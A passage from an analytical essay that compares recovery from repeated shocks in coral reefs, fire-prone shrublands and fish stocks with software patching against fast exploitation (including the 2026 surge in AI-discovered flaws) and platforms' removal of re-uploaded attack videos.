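The next disturbance may already be under way. *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the World Meteorological Organization was forecasting marine heatwaves across the Pacific during a record-breaking El Niño, a periodic warming of that ocean. In *Marine heatwaves are closing the window for coral reef recovery* (GCRMN, 2026), the network report's lead author says that many reefs hit in 2024 will probably have had little more than a year to begin recovering. The report's data end in 2024, so they miss part of the damage from the fourth event and everything since.

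So far the global record looks more like a long decline than a sudden collapse. GCRMN concludes that reefs have not passed a point of no return. Large algae, which can replace coral, have increased by 44 per cent since 1980 and dominate many Caribbean reefs, but they still cover only 6.8 per cent of reefs overall. Coral cover fell by 11 to 49 per cent in four of the network's ten regions, showed no clear long-term change in four others, and rose in the remaining two, both of which had started from a degraded state. Individual reefs also differ. ECO Magazine's *Global Coral Reef Report Finds Australian Reefs Declining* reports that Scott Reef, off north-western Australia, recovered after bleaching in 2016, while other Australian reefs declined after a series of disturbances.

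### Fires that return before plants have set seed

Some shrub species grow back after a fire only from stored seed. The fire kills the adults and makes most of the stored seeds germinate. If another fire comes before the seedlings have produced seed, the species can disappear from the site. Shrubs that resprout from surviving roots are less vulnerable to closely spaced fires.

In southern California, fires have become more frequent near the coast, where growing towns border chaparral, a dense evergreen shrubland. Syphard (2006) notes that chaparral tolerates a range of fire frequencies, but that several consecutive short intervals between fires can threaten some of its species. Syphard uses a landscape simulation to study the long-term effects.

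A warmer and drier climate can make fires more frequent while also causing plants to mature more slowly and establish fewer seedlings. In 2015 the ecologist Neal Enright and colleagues introduced the term "interval squeeze" for this combination. The delta-shock model, in which a system fails when two shocks come too close together, shows how these effects combine. Suppose a shrub needs 10 years to rebuild its seed store and fires come at random, once every 30 years on average. After a fire, the shrub would survive at the site for another 106 years on average. That would fall to 51 years if fires came every 20 years on average, to 76 if the shrub needed 15 years to rebuild its store, and to 38 with both changes. Real shrubs may last longer than this, because recently burned land often has too little fuel to burn again.

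Such a shrub has recovered only when it has refilled its seed store, and a hillside can look green well before then. Similarly, a company that restores a service from its only backup may think it has recovered once the service is running, even though it hasn't yet made another backup.

### Looking recovered

Hillebrand and Kunze (2020), in *Meta-analysis on pulse disturbances reveals differences in functional and compositional recovery*, tested how common such a mismatch is. They combined 508 experiments conducted in the field or in large outdoor enclosures. In each experiment, researchers disturbed a natural community once and compared it with an undisturbed one. The table shows the average differences between them.

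| Measure | Soon after the disturbance | At the end of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | 40% of the undisturbed level | 82% |
| Number of organisms | 53% | 94% |
| Diversity, such as the number of species | 59% | 88% |
| Difference in species composition (0 = identical, 1 = nothing in common) | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Biomass, numbers and diversity largely recovered, but the mix of species hardly did. A community that loses ten species and gains ten others has as many species as before, and the newcomers may produce as much biomass. Lost species may be unable to return because the site is isolated or because other species have taken their place. Hillebrand and Kunze conclude that measures of function alone cannot show whether a restoration has worked. Where composition recovered, function usually recovered too.

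The new species may not withstand the next shock as well as the old ones, as with drought in Holling's African grasslands. Similarly, a content filter might recover to block as much harmful material as before, but without the rules that dealt with a rare kind of attack.

Coral reefs may show the same mismatch. GCRMN estimates that cover fell by 6.6 per cent in the third global event, then rose by about 6 per cent between 2017 and 2019, which would put it within about 1 per cent of its level just before the event. The regrowth estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 10 per cent. If even the fastest-growing species need 10 to 15 years to recover, much of that regrowth can't have been a return to mature reef. The interval between events therefore looks almost long enough for total cover to recover, but far too short for the reef to regain its earlier mix of corals.

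The 508 experiments also count against the idea that ecosystems shift easily into new states. In fewer than 2 per cent of them, the disturbed community moved significantly further from the undisturbed one after the disturbance had ended. But each experiment tested a single disturbance, so they provide little evidence about repeated ones. Most also took place in temperate parts of Europe and North America.

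### Slower recovery as a warning

A system close to a threshold may take longer to recover even from small shocks. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. The fish stock that Meyer and colleagues modelled shows why it happens. The stock holds 100 kilotonnes when full and dies out below 20. Suppose boats take fish continuously instead of in separate harvests. The same growth equation then gives the time the stock needs to make up 63 per cent of a small extra loss.

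| Catch per year (kilotonnes) | Stock settles at | Time to make up 63% of a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 months |
| 30 | 91 | 5 months |
| 50 | 78 | 16 months |
| 52 | 74 | 38 months |

If the catch exceeds 52.5 kilotonnes a year, the stock collapses. Without fishing, losing one kilotonne makes the stock grow faster by about four kilotonnes a year, so it soon replaces the loss. At a catch of 52 kilotonnes a year, the stock is already growing almost as fast as it can, and the same loss speeds up growth by only 0.3 kilotonnes a year. Recovery time is a much clearer warning sign than stock size, since the last step in the table lowers the stock by 5 per cent but more than doubles the recovery time.

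The most direct way to measure slowing is to disturb the system slightly and time its return. Where that is impractical, researchers study natural fluctuations instead. When the effects of random disturbances fade slowly, each observation resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). These effects also pile up, which increases the variance, a measure of how widely the observations spread. For monthly counts of this stock, the correlation between one month and the next would rise from 0.72 without fishing to 0.97 at a catch of 52. The variance would become about nine times as large if the random disturbances stayed the same.

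Experiments have confirmed the effect. In 2012 Lei Dai, Jeff Gore and colleagues reported that yeast populations diluted daily fluctuated more widely and for longer as heavier dilution brought them close to collapse. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in the northern United States over three years, using a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In 2017 Michael Pace, Carpenter and colleagues used such signals to prevent a collapse. They fertilised a lake until the warning statistics passed limits chosen in advance, and then stopped. The algae declined, while a lake that they kept fertilising developed a large bloom.

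These researchers knew which threshold they were approaching and measured often. Ordinary monitoring has detected abrupt changes in advance much less reliably. In 2016 Sarah Burthe and colleagues checked 126 long-term records of marine and freshwater life for abrupt changes in abundance and for two warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation. Only about one in ten of the cases with a warning or an abrupt change had both. False alarms were more common than missed changes.

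One reason is that short records give imprecise estimates. With 40 monthly counts of the unfished stock, the estimated correlation of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.11. A catch of 30 kilotonnes, more than half the fatal level, raises the true correlation only to 0.82, so sampling error could easily hide the change or produce a similar one by chance. Choosing cases after the fact also misleads. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that if researchers simulate stable systems and select those that collapsed by chance, the records often appear to contain warning signs, although nothing had weakened those systems beforehand. Some collapses give no warning because one large shock pushes a healthy system past its threshold.

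More frequent disturbances can cause both false alarms and missed warnings. In the models of Zelnik and colleagues, variance at first rises in proportion to the frequency of disturbances, even though the system recovers from each one as fast as before. Someone monitoring variance could mistake more frequent disturbances for a weaker system. But when disturbances are frequent enough for damaged patches to merge, the whole population can die out. An isolated patch would still recover at its usual speed, so timing recovery from single disturbances would give no warning.

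## Are software flaws exploited faster than they are closed?

Software has better records of attack and repair than reefs or forests do. Investigators date the first known attack on a flaw, and scanning tools log when each machine receives the patch. Attackers now often start using a flaw before a patch exists, and once it is released, organisations take weeks or months to install it everywhere. But attackers never use most flaws, and the first attack on a flaw usually hits only a few organisations.

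### When attackers first use a flaw

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches, put the average time-to-exploit at 63 days in 2018. By 2025 it had fallen to an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the vendor released a patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

This average time-to-exploit covers only flaws that attackers have used, so flaws that nobody attacks can't raise it. The average can also fall when investigators get better at finding early attacks.

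A single extreme case can also distort the mean time from disclosure to exploitation. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) includes a Windows flaw that attackers exploited 182 days before its disclosure. If they had exploited 18 other flaws three days after disclosure, the mean for all 19 would be about minus seven days, even though defenders had three days' notice of 18 of them.

A few extreme values probably don't explain the whole decline, though. Qualys examined 52 flaws with a complete record of early attacks. Attackers used 26 of them before disclosure, three on the day itself and 23 afterwards, so the median time from disclosure to first attack was close to zero. Qualys warns that this group may overrepresent prominent flaws.

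Rapid7, another security company, still finds a positive average. Attackers took three days to exploit high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In the same research, 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 and Mandiant studied different cases, so the gap between minus seven and three days is weak evidence of a trend. By either measure, an organisation that patches once a month will often be too late to prevent the first attacks.

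A patch released after the first attacks can still prevent later ones. Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, allowed a Word document to run malicious code. According to Qualys, hackers linked to China used it against Tibetan organisations weeks before its disclosure in 2022. Russian military intelligence then used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware gangs adopted it later. An ordinary company that installed the patch promptly could have avoided most of these attacks, even though the time-to-exploit was minus 30 days.

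### How long repairs take

Organisations took longer to repair software flaws even as attacks got faster. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) tracks flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. In 2025, the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43, and the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38 per cent to 26. Because they fully fixed only about a quarter, the median probably describes mainly the flaws they did fix.

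The median organisation among the more than 13,000 Verizon studied had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. Software flaws also became the most common way into an organisation and were the starting point of 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent the year before. Verizon's researchers attribute this more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

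When flaws become more frequent and also take longer to fix, the two effects multiply. If flaws appear at random and an organisation has 11 a year, each open for 32 days, the open-hole formula gives an average of about one open flaw, with none open 38 per cent of the time. With 16 a year, each open for 43 days, the average is nearly two, and the organisation has none open only 15 per cent of the time. The formula needs mean repair times and these are medians, so the true share of time with no open flaw is probably lower.

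A flaw is not fully fixed if even one forgotten laptop remains unpatched. Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, counts each flaw on each machine separately. By that count, organisations had closed 91 per cent of cases from the year to October 2025. This is compatible with Verizon's 26 per cent. If a company has patched 91 per cent of its machines and the gaps fall at random, a group of 15 machines has about a one in four chance of being fully patched.

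### What a survival curve shows

A survival curve plots the share of affected machines that remain unpatched over time. Medical researchers use the same method to show how many patients are still alive after treatment. Qualys applied it to more than a billion records about flaws on CISA's list, drawn from over 10,000 organisations.

In 2025, organisations had patched 15 per cent of cases before CISA listed the flaw, which left 85 per cent open. That share fell to 63 per cent after a week, 33 per cent after three weeks and 12 per cent after 90 days.

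The number of fixes rose from 73 million in 2022 to 473 million in 2025, but the share of cases still open after a week also rose, from 56 to 63 per cent. Part of the growth in fixes came from wider coverage in Qualys' data, so the increase overstates how much harder each organisation worked.

The curve also combines machines that organisations patch at very different speeds. The median repair time was consistently under 14 days for flaws in laptops and desktops, but 232 days for one flaw in Cisco's network equipment. Companies can update most laptops automatically, but updating a router or server often means shutting down something that people are using, so the work has to wait for an agreed time.

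### Why mean repair time hides the slowest repairs

Mean repair time usually counts only finished repairs. Suppose 100 machines have the same flaw, and a company patches 90 of them after ten days and leaves the other ten unpatched. Its mean repair time is ten days, even though a tenth of its machines remain open to attack. If it patches the remaining ten after a year, its mean repair time rises to more than 45 days, although the company is now safer.

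A mean doesn't show how repair times are spread, even when it includes the slowest repairs. The median time to close Spring4Shell, a flaw in a common programming framework, was 49 days, but enough machines stayed vulnerable for a year or more to raise the mean to 266 days.

Qualys proposes a measure called the average window of exposure. It starts when attackers have a working exploit and ends when the organisation patches the machine, averaged over all affected machines. For a flaw in WinRAR, a file compression program, attackers had an exploit 110 days before disclosure, and organisations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to patch. The average window was therefore 247 days, and measuring repair time only from disclosure would have left out almost half of it.

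This figure is still an average, and it can't be final while any of the affected systems remain unpatched. About 15 per cent of them had no WinRAR patch a year after disclosure. The average is also measured from a point after exposure began, perhaps years after.

Qualys defines risk mass as the number of machines multiplied by the days each stays vulnerable. The average organisation affected by Follina had about 400 vulnerable machines.

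| Period | Machine-days of exposure | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before disclosure | 12,000 | 36% |
| First 23 days after disclosure | 6,200 | 19% |
| After day 23 | 14,600 | 44% |

Faster patching couldn't have reduced the first figure, because there was no patch to install, but it could have greatly reduced the last one. By day 23 the organisation had patched more than half its machines, yet most of the preventable exposure was still to come.

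Risk mass gives every machine-day equal weight, even though some are more dangerous than others. A day on a server that anyone on the internet can reach is more dangerous than a day on a laptop in a locked office. For most companies, a day after criminals have adopted an exploit is also more dangerous than a day when only one spy agency has it.

### Comparing attack and repair times

For 88 per cent of the 52 flaws that Qualys examined, the average organisation took longer to patch than attackers took to exploit. Qualys counts each of these flaws as a defeat for the defender, but time-to-exploit is measured to the first known attack on any organisation, while the repair time is an average over thousands of organisations. A company that patches on day 20 has still patched in time if the attack on day 2 hit someone else and attackers first target its own systems on day 30. To find out whether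 defenders were faster, researchers would need to know when attackers first targeted each organisation.

Comparing attack and patching times is more informative when defenders had plenty of time to patch before an attack. The first known attack on a flaw in WebLogic, a program for running business software, came 71 days after disclosure, but organisations took 242 days on average to patch it.

Attackers are known to have used only a small share of disclosed flaws. Of the 48,172 disclosed in 2025, Qualys counted 357 (0.74 per cent) that attackers had used, that could be exploited remotely and that had working exploit code. CISA's list of known exploited flaws, which started in 2021, held 1,517 in February 2026, or about one in 200 of all flaws ever disclosed. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws can therefore have only a few that attackers are likely to use, but it must work out which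 ones. Defences around a machine may also block an exploit before anyone installs the patch.

Qualys concludes that human teams can't keep up and that companies need automated repair, which it sells. Tenable, which published *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, also sells security tools and supplied repair data to Verizon. These commercial interests are a reason to check the conclusions against the numbers, though they don't make the data wrong.

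### The surge of 2026

The number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, when the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

The monthly total more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), a news story about Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). In September, experts were still forecasting 96,000 for the full year.

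Most of the increase comes from AI models that search code for flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the increase from April, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. A VulnCheck researcher attributes a majority of the newly found flaws to AI-assisted searching, but only 442 of them, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, to Anthropic's programme. The other AI-assisted finds came from many researchers and companies. Many of the flaws were in code that people had relied on for decades.

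Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster. Before June, they fixed about 100 flaws each on average. July's release fixed 622, September's 975 and October's 1,415, more than 14 times the old average. Microsoft has to write and test each fix, and its customers have more changes to check. The customers don't have to do 14 times as much work, though, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update.

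### Discovery is not exploitation

By most counts, the number of flaws that attackers use has grown more slowly than the number disclosed. In *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, written for Cisco's security research unit, Talos, Rosendahl (2026) compared the figures to the end of September with those of a year earlier. Disclosures had risen by 105 per cent, but additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws had risen by only 37 per cent. Additions had risen by 30 per cent the year before, without a comparable rise in disclosures.

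Microsoft's releases show the same gap. Attackers had used only three of September's 975 flaws, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated 85 of October's 1,415 flaws critical, but only one of the 1,415 was known to be in use. A team that treated every critical flaw as an emergency would have rushed to fix at least 84 that nobody was known to be attacking.

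These counts were made soon after each release, so they can still rise. Attackers took 71 days to start using the WebLogic flaw, and a similar delay would put the first attacks on some of October's flaws in late December. A third of the exploited flaws in Rosendahl's figures dated from 2025 or earlier, so the surge of 2026 may add to CISA's list for years.

Other counts show faster growth in exploitation. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45 per cent more than the 224 it counted for 2025. Google's researchers recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) puts the growth in Google's figures at almost 100 per cent.

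The number of exploited flaws can double even if attackers use the same share of disclosed flaws as before. VulnCheck puts that share at about 1.4 per cent and says it hasn't changed, so if the total doubles, the number exploited rises from roughly 700 a year to 1,400. VulnCheck evidently counts many flaws that CISA doesn't list, so its figures can't show how fast the number of the most dangerous flaws is growing.

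Attackers can also infer where a flaw was by comparing a program before and after a patch to see which code the vendor changed. Google's researchers think AI may be making this easier, since already patched flaws accounted for most of the growth in exploitation. They cite a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group of attackers was using within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Once a patch for a flaw like this is released, customers can stay ahead of attackers only by installing it quickly.

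Public exploit code has also increased, but much of it is useless. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and analyses by mid-August 2026, putting the year's total on course to exceed 2025's by about 40 per cent. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that the staff most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit code. Fake AI-written exploits were also common for well-known flaws.

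### Does repair slow under load?

In a queue with a fixed repair team, waiting times grow faster than the workload. The surge should test this, but the repair records of Verizon and Qualys end in 2025, before it began, so the best available test is the earlier increase in load. An appendix to the Qualys report gives figures for four years, each ending in October. It uses different cut-off dates from the main report, so some of its numbers differ slightly.

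| Year ending October | Cases (millions) | Median days from detection to fix | Open after 7 days | Open after 28 days | Open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69 | 11 | 62% | 45% | 18% |
| 2023 | 121 | 12 | 71% | 35% | 7% |
| 2024 | 296 | 9 | 60% | 27% | 5% |
| 2025 | 527 | 9 | 68% | 35% | 9% |

The number of cases rose by 78 per cent from 2024 to 2025. The median repair time stayed at nine days, but the share of cases still open after four weeks rose from 27 to 35 per cent. Qualys concludes that teams worked as fast as before but had too much to do.

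These figures look more like the result of fixing urgent flaws first than of fixing flaws in the order they arrived, which would have delayed most repairs. About half of the completed repairs were as quick as ever, but more of the other flaws stayed open for months or were never fixed. The median can't show this because it covers only completed repairs.

The mean is even more misleading here. Qualys presents its fall from 32 days to 24 as an improvement, but the number of cases still open at year's end rose from 11 million to 47 million. If those were the slowest repairs, leaving them unfinished would lower the mean even if no one worked faster.

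Organisations had fixed a smaller share of cases before CISA listed the flaw in 2025 than in 2024, with 86 per cent still open on the day of listing, up from 80 per cent. This accounts for about four of the eight percentage points by which the one-week figure worsened. Repairs after listing also slowed. Of the cases open on the day of listing, the share still open four weeks later rose from 34 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025.

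In the earlier years, more work did not always mean slower repair. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of cases more than doubled, yet organisations did better on every measure in the table. Teams can handle more cases by adding staff, automating updates or getting better at choosing what to fix. Even in 2025, the share of cases still open after four weeks was lower than in 2022, when CISA's list was new. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the main report's foreword that the share open after 30 days has worsened.

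Verizon's figures fit the queue model better. The median organisation had 45 per cent more listed flaws to patch in 2025, and its median repair time rose by 34 per cent. If the queue formula applied, a single team with fixed capacity would have slowed even more, from 32 days to about 57. The actual slowdown may have been smaller because organisations added capacity or because several teams worked in parallel. Comparing two years can't show which explanation is right, or that the extra load caused the delay.

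Evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Dontje writes that large vendors can handle the pressure for now, but flaw reports are flooding open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the backlog forced programmes on the HackerOne platform to close. These had collected flaw reports for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, and for other open-source software. Closing them protects staff from overload but may leave flaws unreported until an attacker finds them.

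The surge may ease. Linux creator Linus Torvalds saw signs in November that the number of patches had peaked, and Talos expects the numbers to level off once AI has worked through old code.

### When patches cause outages

A patch changes working software, so it can break something. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report on these outages as a sign that the rush to patch is causing failures.

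The timing alone is weak evidence that a patch caused an outage, since large organisations also have outages in quiet months. Each case needs its own investigation. The risk is still plausible, because a company that has to install more updates in the same period has less time to test each one.

Installing more patches causes more outages, even if the patches' quality stays the same. If one update in 500 causes an outage, a company that installs ten a month will have an outage about every four years, while one that installs 100 a month will have one every five months. If hurried testing doubles the failure rate, the second company will have an outage every two and a half months. Each outage also occupies people who would otherwise be installing patches, so the backlog of patches grows.

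Delaying a patch is safer for some flaws than for others. A week of testing adds little risk if attackers will probably never use the flaw, but it may do more harm than an outage if they are already using it on machines like the company's own. Severity scores alone don't distinguish these cases because they measure how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends also considering whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the machine is and what the business would lose.

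Constant emergencies also wear out the people who do the repairs. Largent (2026) argues in *The internet needs a nap (and you do, too)* that security teams should put their own stability and knowledge of their systems ahead of reactive patching. Woods's account of decompensation is a reason to take this seriously, since repair times can stay steady even as reserves shrink.

### Attacks on recovery itself

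Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, have learned to attack the victim's ability to recover quickly. Kutscher writes that in 2025 they targeted backups, the services that manage user accounts, and the systems that run virtual machines (software copies of computers that share one physical machine), a tactic Mandiant calls recovery denial. The models of repeated shocks don't account for this tactic, because they assume the defender controls recovery time.

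An attacker who deletes the backups removes the victim's usual way to restore its files. An attacker who takes over the account system can create administrator accounts that still work after the victim changes its passwords, so restored machines may not be safe to use. Encrypting the storage beneath the virtual machines stops all of them at once. The victim then has to pay or rebuild. It may have prepared to lose a few servers but now has to replace everything, including the tools it had planned to rebuild with.

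The attack does more damage and the victim repairs the damage more slowly, which are two of the failures that a defender would normally plan for separately. Slower recovery also makes a second attack more likely to come before the repair is complete, which is how systems fail in the delta-shock model.

Companies are often slow to patch the systems they need for recovery. Qualys found that one flaw in Veeam, a backup program, took a median of 116 days and a mean of 196 days to repair. A company that patches its laptops within two weeks may therefore leave its backups vulnerable for months.

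There is some evidence that victims still recover without the attackers' help. Ransomware was involved in 48 per cent of the breaches that Verizon studied, up from 44 per cent, but 69 per cent of ransomware victims didn't pay. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Some who refused may have accepted permanent losses, so these figures don't show how well or how quickly they recovered.

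A patch also does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so an organisation can record a flaw as fixed and still have an intruder. Some spying groups install backdoors on network devices, and these can survive restarts and standard repairs. Mandiant found cases where this access had lasted nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. CISA now marks some flaws on its list to show that organisations must also check for signs of a break-in.

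Much less is known about how often attackers hit the same victim again before it recovers. The closest evidence is that 30 per cent of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with access gained in an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. Often one group breaks in and passes its access to another. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Security teams may therefore no longer have time to respond to the first alert before the handover.

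These handovers are stages of one intrusion, so they don't show how often an organisation suffers a new one after recovering. The victim lists that gangs publish don't show this reliably either. Verizon warns that gangs reuse old breaches, repost their partners' and invent others, so a company listed twice may have been attacked once or not at all. A reliable count would need the date of each attack on the same organisation and the date it recovered from the previous one.

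## How fast must platforms remove material that keeps being uploaded again?

Deleting a video does not remove the copies people have already saved, and anyone who has one can upload it again. Platforms therefore have to stop the same material repeatedly, and each copy they miss can lead to others. A software patch, by contrast, closes a flaw on every machine that installs it.

### The Christchurch video

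On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's account in Rosen (2019), *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, the stream lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. Nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook took it down, it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

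In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, or 17 a second. It blocked 1.2 million during upload and removed the other 300,000 after they had appeared. The original had only 4,000 views, so most of the uploaders must have got the video elsewhere. Some recorded it from television news or filmed a computer screen with a phone. Others worked together on edits meant to defeat Facebook's filters.

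*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch attack video and shared them with other companies through a common database. Facebook also began matching soundtracks, which often stayed the same when the picture had changed too much to recognise.

### How fingerprint matching works

The database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017. It holds hashes, which are strings of digits used to identify pictures and videos. In a simple version of the method, a program shrinks a picture to 64 squares and records one digit for each, showing whether it is brighter or darker than average. Saving the picture at lower quality barely changes the digits, so the program can treat two pictures as a match if only a few of the 64 differ. Cropping the picture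 or filming it at an angle shifts its contents into different squares, so the match may fail.

A platform that finds attack footage computes its hash and adds it to the database. When someone uploads the same footage to a second platform, that platform computes the hash, finds the match and decides what to do under its own rules, since the database does not remove anything automatically. At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Before Christchurch it covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Members afterwards extended it to attackers' own recordings.

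Blocking a copy at upload also prevents the copies people would have made from it. If a filter blocks four in five uploads, as Facebook's did, the number of visible copies grows only if each one leads, on average, to more than five attempted uploads. With a filter that blocks nine in ten, the threshold is ten. But this calculation covers only copies made from footage on the platform, and much of the Christchurch footage came from elsewhere.

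Hash matching can't recognise footage that nobody has hashed yet, and it doesn't help with imitations. GPAHE's *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026) describes videos that TikTok removed in October 2026 after outside groups reported them. Some of the 37 recreated mass shootings inside a video game.

### Did later responses become faster?

After Christchurch, GIFCT's members also agreed on a crisis protocol for alerting one another and sharing hashes while an attack is still in the news. They first used it in October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Companies first contacted one another at about 8 a.m. Eastern time (5 a.m. Pacific), according to GIFCT (2019), and the protocol was activated about five hours later, at 1:09 p.m. Eastern, according to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*.

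In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. The stream had at most 28 viewers, but millions of people later saw copies, according to *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British regulator Ofcom. Twitch cut the stream off within two minutes of the first violence, whereas the Christchurch stream had run for 17 minutes without Facebook stepping in. Someone still had time to copy the Buffalo stream. New York's governor and attorney general concluded that "two minutes is still too much", BuzzFeed News reported.

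GIFCT's members added about 870 distinct items in the 26 hours after they activated the protocol for Buffalo. Of these, 130 were videos, far fewer than the 800 that Facebook alone had found in 2019, though Facebook may have counted differently. The database could not yet hold hashes of the attacker's manifesto as a PDF, or links to copies on sites outside the forum, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022). The number of distinct items also doesn't show how many people uploaded or watched the footage. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) reports that members added 826 distinct items in 31 hours after an attack in Kuching, Malaysia, in October 2026, so people still make hundreds of versions within a day or so.

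Meanwhile, attacks have become more frequent. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 13 responses to footage or images made by attackers between March 2019 and the end of 2025, and ten more in 2026, up to 10 November. GIFCT redefined its categories in September 2025, which may explain part of the rise. Four of the nine gaps between the ten attacks in 2026 were six days or less, compared with about two expected if the timing were random, but nine gaps are too few to show that the attacks cluster.

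The responses I've described took one to three days. GIFCT closed the one for an attack in Banga, in the Philippines, at 2:32 p.m. on 21 September (GIFCT) and apparently opened the next, for an attack in Rome, about 40 minutes later (GIFCT).

 Had the Rome attack come a day earlier, members would have been handling both at once.

Recovering fully from an attack takes much longer than responding to it. The Buffalo gunman wrote that he first saw the Christchurch footage on the message board 4chan, and he copied large parts of that attacker's manifesto. Two teenagers who killed three people at a San Diego mosque in May 2026 also named the Christchurch gunman as a model, according to Associated Press' *Teen charged for recording livestream of San Diego mosque shooting* (2026). The copies that platforms miss may therefore help cause another attack years after the uploads have slowed.

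### How much harm does fast removal prevent?

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, estimate how much fast removal helps using a Hawkes process, the model used earlier for attacks that inspire imitations. Here, a harmful post that nobody removes directly triggers an average of n more harmful posts. If n is below 1, the same sum as for imitated attacks gives an average total of 1/(1 − n) posts, including the first.

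Now suppose the platform removes every harmful post a fixed time after it appears. By then each post has triggered only m others, where m is smaller than n, so the total falls to 1/(1 − m). The share of posts prevented is

(n − m)/(1 − m).

The gap between m and n depends on the content half-life, the time a post takes to trigger half of the posts it will directly trigger. Schneider and Rizoiu cite half-lives of 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. If a platform removes posts after one half-life, m is half of n.

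For tweets with the hashtag #climatescam, they estimated a typical n of 0.75 and a half-life of 7.5 minutes. Without removal, one post leads to a total of four, including itself. If the platform removes each post after 7.5 minutes, m is 0.375, the total is 1/0.625 = 1.6, and removal prevents 60 per cent of the posts. The same formulas give the other rows of the table. The last column keeps n at 0.75 but uses Facebook's half-life.

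| Each post removed after | Posts it has triggered by then | Total posts | Share prevented | Share prevented if half-life is 105 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 0.38 | 1.6 | 60% | 68% |
| 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% | 62% |
| 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% | 52% |
| 1 week | 0.69 | 3.2 | 20% | 45% |

In this model, removing a post after 24 hours, or more than 190 half-lives, still prevents some further posts because interest fades quickly at first and then very slowly. A #climatescam post triggers half of its direct successors in 7.5 minutes, three-quarters in about two hours and seven-eighths in 34 hours. If interest instead halved every 7.5 minutes, removal after an hour would prevent only about 1 per cent of the posts. The case for a 24-hour deadline therefore depends on how much attention old posts still get.

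Removal also prevents a larger share of the posts on topics that spread more. For #americafirst, n was 0.44 and the half-life was 14 minutes. Removing posts after 24 hours would cut each post's direct successors by 19 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for #climatescam, but it would prevent only 13 per cent of all posts. Chains are longer when n is higher, so each prevented post would have led to more posts. Schneider and Rizoiu recommend that people who flag harmful posts concentrate on those with an n above 0.8.

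The model fits reposts better than saved copies. Once someone has downloaded a video, removing the post they got it from no longer stops them from uploading it. Also, the estimates come from political hashtags, where most posts were legal, and attack footage may spread differently.

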